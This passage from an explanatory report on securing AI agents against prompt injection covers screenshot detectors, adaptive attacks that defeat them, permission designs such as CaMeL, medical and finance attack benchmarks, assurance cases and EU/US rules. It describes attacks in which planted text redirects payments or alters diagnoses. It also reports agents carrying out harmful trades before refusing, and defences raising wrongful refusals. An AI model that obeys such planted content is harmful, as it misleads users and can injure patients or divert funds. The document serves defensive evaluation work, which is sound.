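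Boris Cherny of Anthropic comes closest to disagreeing with the National Cyber Security Centre. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that the attack success rate falls to "~0" when Claude Code combines a resistant model with injection detectors and its automatic permission classifier. The two views are compatible, because Cherny was describing measured results for a combination of defences in a coding agent, whereas David C doubts that a model can guarantee resistance. A company that pays a few invoices might accept a very low measured rate, but a bank that processes millions would still have to plan for the attacks that succeed.

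Training also does not protect against false information that contains no instruction. If the invoice with the account number ending in 17 arrives by email, a well-trained model would probably ignore a hidden line telling it to pay an account ending in 71. But if a forger had changed the printed number, the model would still pay the forged account.

### Detecting attacks in a screenshot

A detector examines a page or file before the agent acts on it. PhantomLint checks documents for hidden text. Du and colleagues' SnapGuard checks screenshots by measuring how varied the image is and searching its text for instructions.

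The visual check starts with the gradient at each pixel, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. SnapGuard then calculates how much the size of the gradient varies across the screenshot *x*:

$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x\rVert^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x\rVert\big]\big)^2.$$

A page with photographs and small print mixes sharp edges with smooth areas, so its φ is high. Du and colleagues found that pages with injected content tend to be smoother. Two ordinary examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ falls below a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless pages.

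For the text check, SnapGuard runs OCR on the original screenshot and on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted to make faint text stand out. It then searches the results for requests for a click or a password, invitations to open a link, and instructions for the agent to abandon its task.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. It detected 66% of the attacks on average, with false alarms on 4% of harmless individual images and 14% of harmless screenshots. Without the visual check, detection fell to 49%. Each image took 1.81 seconds on an ordinary processor, almost all of it for OCR. GPT-4o, used as a detector, took 14.50 seconds and caught 55% of attacks with no false alarms.

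The two detectors missed different attacks. GPT-4o caught 84 to 93% of the attacks that used pop-ups, messages or forum posts, but almost none of those that altered pixels. SnapGuard caught 75% of altered product pictures when it received them as separate images, but only 13% of a related attack in full screenshots.

False alarms would be the main problem in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 screenshots contain an attack. At its average detection rate and its false-alarm rate for screenshots, SnapGuard would catch about 7 of the 10 attacks and raise about 139 false alarms. Only one alarm in 22 would be real, so an agent that stopped for every alarm would be tiresome to use.

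A company could screen emailed invoices in the same way and hold any that were flagged. This might catch a crude instruction to pay the account ending in 71. It would miss a forged account number, and it might also miss a polite notice that the supplier has changed banks, because honest suppliers send such notices too.

### When the attacker knows the defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark of 360 page instances based on ten real websites. Each page has a pop-up with an ordinary-looking request, such as to sign in again. The button downloads a file or leads to a page the attacker controls, but the screenshot does not show its destination. An attack succeeds if the agent requests the file, types something into the attacker's sign-in form or grants a permission before the defence intervenes.

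The adaptive attacker knows what the defence examines and how it decides, but does not have its weights. For each page, the attacker may test up to ten versions on the defended agent and learn from the responses. The attacker may change only the wording of the pop-up and the background. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes the new versions, so a skilled person with more time might do better.

Half the pages were for browser-use agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of clickable elements, and the other half were for computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for the fixed pages and then for the adapted ones.

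| Defence | Browser-use: fixed | Browser-use: adapted | Computer-use: fixed | Computer-use: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | Not tested | 92.0 | Not tested |
| Written warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| WARD-2B, a trained page classifier | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
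| Worked examples of caution in the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 91.9 |

The average success rate of adaptive attacks is 91.99% against 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents and 91.87% against 10 for computer-use agents. These high averages are only partly due to adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Adaptation raised attack success most against the few defences that had worked, and SnapGuard alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the browser-use average.

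How well a defence appears to work also depends on which fixed attacks are used to test it. WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced the success rate of the more explicit VPI-Bench pop-ups against browser-use agents to zero. A developer who tested WARD-2B only on those pop-ups would have expected nearly complete protection, but the fixed AdaptiveVPI pages succeeded against it 87% of the time.

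DeAction held up best on browser-use agents, but it also stopped the agents in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, where the other detectors raised no false alarms. Retraining WARD-2B on the study's attack pages reduced the attack success rate from 87.0% to zero but raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 76.7%, so the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 87.0% was measured on fixed pages, so the experiment does not show whether the retrained detector would resist a new adaptive attack.

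The study's agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is much weaker than the models behind commercial browser agents. Attack pages that had succeeded against it worked 84 to 95% of the time on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, without further changes. The study did not test a leading commercial model, so its results do not contradict Anthropic's low figures for Opus 5. They do suggest that adding a detector to a vulnerable model gives little protection.

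### Limits that do not depend on the model's judgement

The AdaptiveVPI attacks on sign-in details needed the agent to open a page on the attacker's site. Software that allowed the agent to visit only approved sites would have blocked that step however the pop-up was worded, because it would check only the address. The benchmark did not test this defence.

Permissions of this kind can apply to each site separately. To pay the invoice, the agent needs to read the user's email and make a payment at the bank. If the software grants just those two permissions, a hidden instruction cannot make the agent forward the inbox or post the user's data on a forum. The instruction might still change the account number, because the agent has permission to make payments. The user also has to choose the sites in advance, which is difficult for an open-ended task such as comparing kettles across many shops.

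CaMeL, a design from 2025, restricts the agent more closely. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, explains that it derives the sequence of actions only from the user's request, so nothing the agent reads later can change that sequence. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and where the software may send it. The invoice task might work like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the kettle supplier's latest invoice. A model that sees only this request plans the steps, which are to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
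2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the two numbers. It has no tools, so it cannot act on anything the invoice tells it to do.
3. The software labels both numbers as coming from an email.
4. Before paying, the software applies the company's rule that account numbers must come from the supplier record. If the invoice shows 71 and the record shows 17, it stops.

A hidden instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. An instruction to pay 71 may still mislead the second model, but the final rule catches the wrong number. The protection depends on the rules as well as the design, because if the company had allowed account numbers from emails, the software would have followed its plan and paid the attacker.

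On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed most tasks with provable security, with some loss of usefulness. The guarantee covers which actions and data flows are possible, but not whether an invoice is genuine. The design is less suited to requests such as "do what this email asks", which an agent cannot fully plan before reading the email.

Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, is simpler to apply. An agent working without supervision should combine at most two of the following in one session: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. Paying an emailed invoice involves all three. A company could have the agent draft the payment in a session that cannot send money, or ask a person to approve each payment, though users often approve requests out of habit.

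An agent that obeys the Rule of Two can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted input and can act on it could buy the wrong kettle, even without access to private data.

### A redesigned healthcare system

Kearns tested several limits together in an application that writes medical reports, including ones that state whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had every tool and received all the data. The new design followed TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the consultancy Gartner. Four agents divided the work, each limited to its own list of tools, and the application built their prompts on the server, where users could not alter them. A detector also screened each request, and no agent kept conversation history between requests.

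The tests were run in May and June 2026 on five small commercial models, using synthetic patient records. Attackers could plant text in a free-text field of the patient's record or in the records of similar X-rays that the system retrieved. The redesign reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 25% for text fields and from 31% to 10% for retrieved records. It also removed a third route, in which a user altered the request on its way to the server, which had succeeded 59% of the time.

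The results depended strongly on what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through a text field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

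No attack revealed a patient's record under the new design, compared with seven under the old one. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model was still misled into trying to use the forbidden tool, but the software blocked the call. The detector contributed less, stopping at most 6 of the 43 attacks that worked only on the original system.

The new design also raised the share of reports that met all the accuracy criteria from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. Reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer to produce. The cost per report rose by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by 51% for GPT-4.1-nano on Covid-19 reports.

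Kearns measured these gains against a deliberately insecure starting point. He tested the changes together, so the individual contribution of most of them is unknown, and he ran each attack only once per model and design. He also scored the results by himself and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. Most importantly for a comparison with AdaptiveVPI, he did not test adaptive attacks on the finished system.

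### When the output is the harm

Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded against the redesigned system, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its stated probability. The software can prevent tool misuse by withholding a permission, but changing a diagnosis requires only that the agent write a report, which is its job. The most persistent attacks looked like legitimate clinical notes, which the agent had good reason to read.

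A pathology agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still have the same weakness. Suppose it reads an outside laboratory's slide and the patient's history, and can only send a draft report to the hospital's pathologist. An instruction on the slide cannot make it leak the history or order a treatment, but can still make it report a cancer as healthy tissue, which harms the patient if the pathologist believes it.

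The payment agent has a similar weakness, since a permitted payment can go to the wrong account, but the software can check the account against the supplier record. There is no equivalent record of the correct diagnosis, because the purpose of the examination is to find it.

Kearns's system includes Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of Covid-19 from an X-ray. In the tested design, a language model passed this estimate to the report, so injected text could change it. As a partial remedy, Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy the estimate into the finished report and flag any sentence that disagrees with it, but he did not test this.

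The remedy protects a correct measurement from later interference but cannot fix one that was wrong from the start. If a universal pattern has corrupted a pathology encoder's features, the software will copy the wrong result. If smoothing the image has not prevented the error, the hospital would need evidence from outside the altered image to catch it, such as a separate stain or the findings of a pathologist who examines the glass slide before reading the agent's report.

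## Evidence needed before deployment

No defence tested so far stops every attack, and agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. An organisation that wants to use an agent therefore has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular job. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify such a decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

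### Claim, argument and evidence

The company with the invoice agent might claim that the agent will never pay an account outside the supplier record. It could argue that ordinary software checks every payment against the record, and that the agent has no permission to edit it. It could support this with the results of attempts to get other account numbers past the check and a log of everyone who has changed the record. The claim would hold even if a hidden instruction misled the model, so the model's resistance to injections matters little. If the company claimed instead that the agent ignores hidden instructions, it would need extensive tests of the model.

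Writing out the argument also exposes its assumptions. A fraudster might phone the accounts department and persuade an employee to change a supplier's bank details. The agent would then pay the fraudster, and the claim would still be true. A company that wants the money to reach the supplier has to add a claim about how employees change bank details.

An assurance case lapses when one of its assumptions stops being true, so it should list the changes that would end it. These include a new model version, a new tool, a new type of document, and a newly published attack that the tests did not cover. Some changes are easy to miss. In the healthcare application that Kearns redesigned, each agent could call only the tools on its own list, but an outside server could have changed what a permitted tool did without the application detecting it. Kearns did not test this attack. He suggests pinning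 the tools, which means rejecting any tool whose definition differs from the approved one.

### What a clean test result supports

A low attack success rate (ASR) gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are often not independent, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and an average rate does not show how far they depend on one another. Suppose two products both have an average ASR of 1%. Every attempt on product A has an independent 1% chance of working, while the attack on product B always works on one target in 100 and never on the others. A test with one attempt per target would give about 1% for both. After 100 attempts per target, the attacker would have succeeded on about 63% of A's targets but still only 1% of B's. A tester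 can tell the products apart only by attacking the same targets repeatedly.

Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which left an upper bound of about 2.3% on the true rate. Such a bound, at the usual 95% level, is the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%, and one success would raise it to about 1.6%. A developer would need about 3,000 trials without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. A clean result in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

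The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. If a developer tests ten web pages 30 times each, the result is strong evidence about those ten pages but much weaker evidence about others. In the worst case, where every run of a page gives the same result, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound for new pages is 26%.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

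In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) showed how much new attacks can change a test result. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark.

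The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the agent's exact task.

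CAISI also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rise was smaller than independent attempts would have produced. The average combined tasks of very different severity. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since a rare theft of files may matter more than frequent harmless emails.

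The model is now old, but a later competition found successful attacks on newer ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. None of these models is therefore immune, but the result does not show that attacks usually succeed. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, so a single success would be a very low rate. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant.

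Attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A company testing an agent should therefore include attacks that have beaten the most resistant models, because resisting attacks designed for weaker models is little evidence that the agent is secure.

### Harmful actions in simulated workplaces

An agent's resistance to attack also depends on its job. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of more than 50 services across 14 fields, including medicine and finance. An automated attacker designed each attack against an agent built on GPT-5.1, with up to ten rounds of revision. The researchers selected attacks that had worked and replayed them unchanged on other agents. A program then checked the simulated system for the intended harm, such as private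 data reaching the attacker's account.

In the medical environment, agents use patient records to suggest diagnoses, plan treatments and prepare bills. The harmful actions include changing a diagnosis, prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to, ordering needlessly expensive tests or drugs, inflating a bill and misusing personal data. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Agent software | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, third party | ASR, malicious user |
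|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 86.1 | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.8 | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9 | 49.1 | 62.7 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 91.0 | 19.1 | 30.4 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 43.1 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0 | 65.9 | 81.0 |

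A hospital needs test results for the complete product in its own field. An overall score can be misleading about a single field. Claude Code resisted malicious users best across all 14 fields, with an attack success rate of 26.9%, but its rate in medicine was 75.1%, the second highest in the table. Test scores for the model alone are not enough either, because the software around it also affects the results. With GPT-5.2, malicious users succeeded 71.1% of the time on OpenAI's software and 43.1% on OpenClaw, while the success rate for third parties hardly differed.

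The agents' refusals were also uneven. When the researchers openly asked for a drug the patient was allergic to, the agents complied about 47% of the time on average, but they never complied with an open request to misuse personal data. One possible reason is that safety training covers privacy more thoroughly than drug allergies, even though allergic reactions can be fatal.

In Chen and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.4 had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.2 against both kinds of attacker, which contradicts their statement that GPT-5.4 traded robustness for greater ability. Its rates were still high, so the improvement does not make it safe to use without other protection.

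The attack success rates do not estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked on one agent. Attacks adapted to each agent could succeed more often. The medical tasks use records, so they do not show how well an agent reads a pathology slide.

The finance tests include the main threat to the invoice agent, an attack in which planted content diverts a legitimate payment to the attacker's account. It succeeded 68.8% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro and never with Claude Opus 4.6. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 16 such tasks. With no successes in 16 trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is still about 17%, which is weak evidence of safety for a company that pays thousands of invoices.

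Attacks worked best when they changed a detail of a task the user had requested. Averaged across the agents, instructions to buy more shares than the user wanted succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for instructions to sell everything and transfer the money. Tests should therefore include small changes to legitimate tasks, such as a different account number on a real invoice, as well as obvious thefts.

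An agent can cause harm before it refuses. On OpenAI's software, GPT-5.2 resisted 97 attacks by malicious users in the finance tests, but in about a quarter of them it carried out harmful actions, such as trades or emails, before it stopped. A test that counts only completed attacks would record these as successful defences.

### How severe the harm is

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injections, scores each answer from 0 to 4 by the harm it could do to a patient. To separate moderate from severe harm, it reports an attack success rate (ASR), which counts scores of 2 or more, and a clinical harm event rate, which counts only scores of 3 or 4.

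The attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of severe harm can differ greatly. When the planted text was in a retrieved document, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both had an ASR of 59.4%, but the rate of severe harm was 1.6% for Qwen and 37.5% for Llama. A hospital that compared only the ASR would have considered the two models equally dangerous.

Across 13 models with no added defences, the rate of severe harm ranged from 1.6 to 64.1% when the attack came through a retrieved document and from 64.2 to 98.5% when it came through the user's message. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Several models trained on medical text were among the least safe.

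Defences sometimes made models less safe or less useful. A stricter system prompt reduced severe harm through retrieved documents from 7.8% to 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B, but raised severe harm through the user's message from 76.1% to 86.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A combination of defences more than doubled the share of harmless questions that Meditron-70B wrongly refused, from 16.0% to 33.6%. A developer therefore has to test a defence on the model it will protect, with both attacks and ordinary questions.

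MPIB's total of 9,697 cases is misleading because only 1,226 are attacks. The paper's verdict count works out at 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks for each model and defence. Qwen's 1.6% is one case in 64, with an upper confidence bound of about 7%.

A language model judged the answers, and 27% of its verdicts were unreadable. Lee and colleagues cautiously counted these as severe harm, which may have inflated the harm rates considerably. Two doctors who scored 300 answers agreed well with each other, but this does not show that the language model agreed with them.

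MPIB also assumes that the agent has already retrieved the planted document. The overall risk is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{retrieved}),$$

and the benchmark measures only the last term. If an agent retrieved the document for 5% of questions and then gave a severely harmful answer 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 1%. The hospital would have to measure the 5% on its own document store.

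### Binding rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has been in force since 2024 and was amended in 2026. It puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

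Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of tests, so a developer has to justify what is appropriate for the system, for example with an assurance case. A stop button and an instruction to review each action would be weak evidence of effective oversight by themselves, because testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products,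 which include medical devices according to the National Law Review.

An agent that scores job applications is normally a high-risk system because employment is a listed field. Software sold to diagnose cancer from slides is also normally high-risk, because it is a regulated medical product. An agent that pays invoices or makes purchases usually isn't high-risk, but general laws on data protection, payments and consumer rights still apply.

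Software that analyses pathology images for diagnosis already has to meet the EU's rules for in vitro diagnostics, which cover tests on samples taken from the body. Software intended to diagnose or stage cancer normally belongs to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must show that the product performs well enough for its intended use, manage its risks and protect it against unauthorised access.

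These rules may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) aims to simplify the rules for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. It would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which helps determine how the act applies to medical products. The proposal creates no obligations unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

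In the United States, software that analyses medical images for diagnosis is generally a medical device. Since 2023, the law has required companies seeking approval for devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the software's components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

### Official advice

FDA guidance explains how a company can meet its legal duties, but the recommendations are not law. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers model threats, test security and plan updates over the life of a device. In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on devices that use AI, which recommends describing the training and test data, checking performance in relevant groups of patients, and monitoring the device after sale. These draft recommendations support testing a pathology agent on slides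 from several laboratories and scanners.

In January 2026, NIST's CAISI also asked companies and researchers how they measure and improve the security of agents, MeriTalk reports. CAISI wants to use the answers to develop guidelines and evaluation methods. The request is a consultation, not a standard that companies can comply with. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is advice and has no legal force either.

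| Rule or document | Status | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Law, requirements apply from 2 December 2027 | Agents that score job applications |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Law, requirements apply from 2 August 2028 | Pathology agents sold as medical products |
| EU rules for in vitro diagnostics | Law, already applies | Pathology agents |
| US law on device cybersecurity | Law, already applies | Pathology agents that can connect to the internet |
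| European Commission's December 2025 proposal | Proposal | Pathology agents |
| FDA guidance | Advice | Pathology agents |
| CAISI's January 2026 request | Consultation | All agents |
| National Cyber Security Centre article | Advice | All agents |

### Three example cases

The cases below are the author's own constructions. Their limits and thresholds are illustrations, and no regulator has endorsed them.

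| | Invoice agent | Shopping agent | Pathology agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No payment goes to an account outside the supplier record, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments has a wrong amount | A misled agent can cost the user at most £50 and cannot reach the user's other accounts | Pathologists miss no more cancers with the agent's draft than without it |
| Required tests | Attempts to get other accounts past the payment check; new attacks with hidden text and altered images; 3,000 past invoices with known amounts, including poor scans | Dark patterns, planted instructions and altered pictures on copies of approved shops, with 100 attempts per page; attempts to get around the spending limit | Slides from the hospital's own scanners with true, false and no labels; a study of pathologists working with and without drafts, some deliberately wrong |
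| Permitted actions | Read the invoice mailbox and prepare payments, but not edit the supplier record or send email | Visit approved shops in a separate browser profile and pay with a prepaid card that holds £50 | Open slides with valid signatures and write a draft, but not issue reports or order tests |
| Monitoring | Compare the text layer with the VLM's reading of every invoice; check 300 payments by hand each month | Compare the basket and delivery address with the user's request before payment; record every page and action | Compare each draft with the pathologist's own finding, separately for each scanner; have a second pathologist reread a random sample |
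| Stop condition | A payment outside the record, a rate of wrong amounts above the limit, or a new model or parser | An attempt to open an unapproved site or change the delivery address, or a new model or tool | A missed cancer linked to a wrong draft, or a new scanner, stain, encoder or model |

The sample-size calculation requires testing the invoice agent on 3,000 past invoices, and the claim about amounts holds only if the agent reads all of them correctly. The monthly check is much weaker because, at 300 payments a month with no errors, the company would need ten months to reach the same upper bound and would have to restart the count with each new model. The company should therefore repeat the full test after each update. An employee also has to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number the company already holds.

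The claim for the shopping agent is that an attack can do only limited damage, not that attacks will be rare. The prepaid card limits the user's loss whatever a malicious page gets the agent to do. These limits make the agent less useful, because it could not book a holiday or search unfamiliar shops. They also don't ensure that the user gets the right kettle, though the comparison before payment would catch a wrong one if the request was specific enough. The tests should include requests to the shop's own assistant, since Rufus completed an order that OpenAI's safeguards had prevented Atlas from placing.

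The pathology claim is the hardest to support. If pathologists miss 2% of cancers without the agent and 3% with it, a study comparing separate groups of cases would need about 3,800 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same pathologists read the same slides with and without the agent could require fewer cases, but they might remember some of the slides. Many hospitals could not collect enough cases before deployment, so they would have to start with a small trial and keep measuring the miss rate.

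Slides with false labels would show whether the agent copies pen notes, as earlier models did. Deliberately wrong drafts would show how often pathologists accept the agent's mistakes. Researchers should use these drafts only on past cases, where they cannot affect a patient's care. In routine work, pathologists should record their own finding before they open the agent's draft. This reduces the time the agent can save, but otherwise the hospital could not tell whether a pathologist agreed with the agent or simply followed it.
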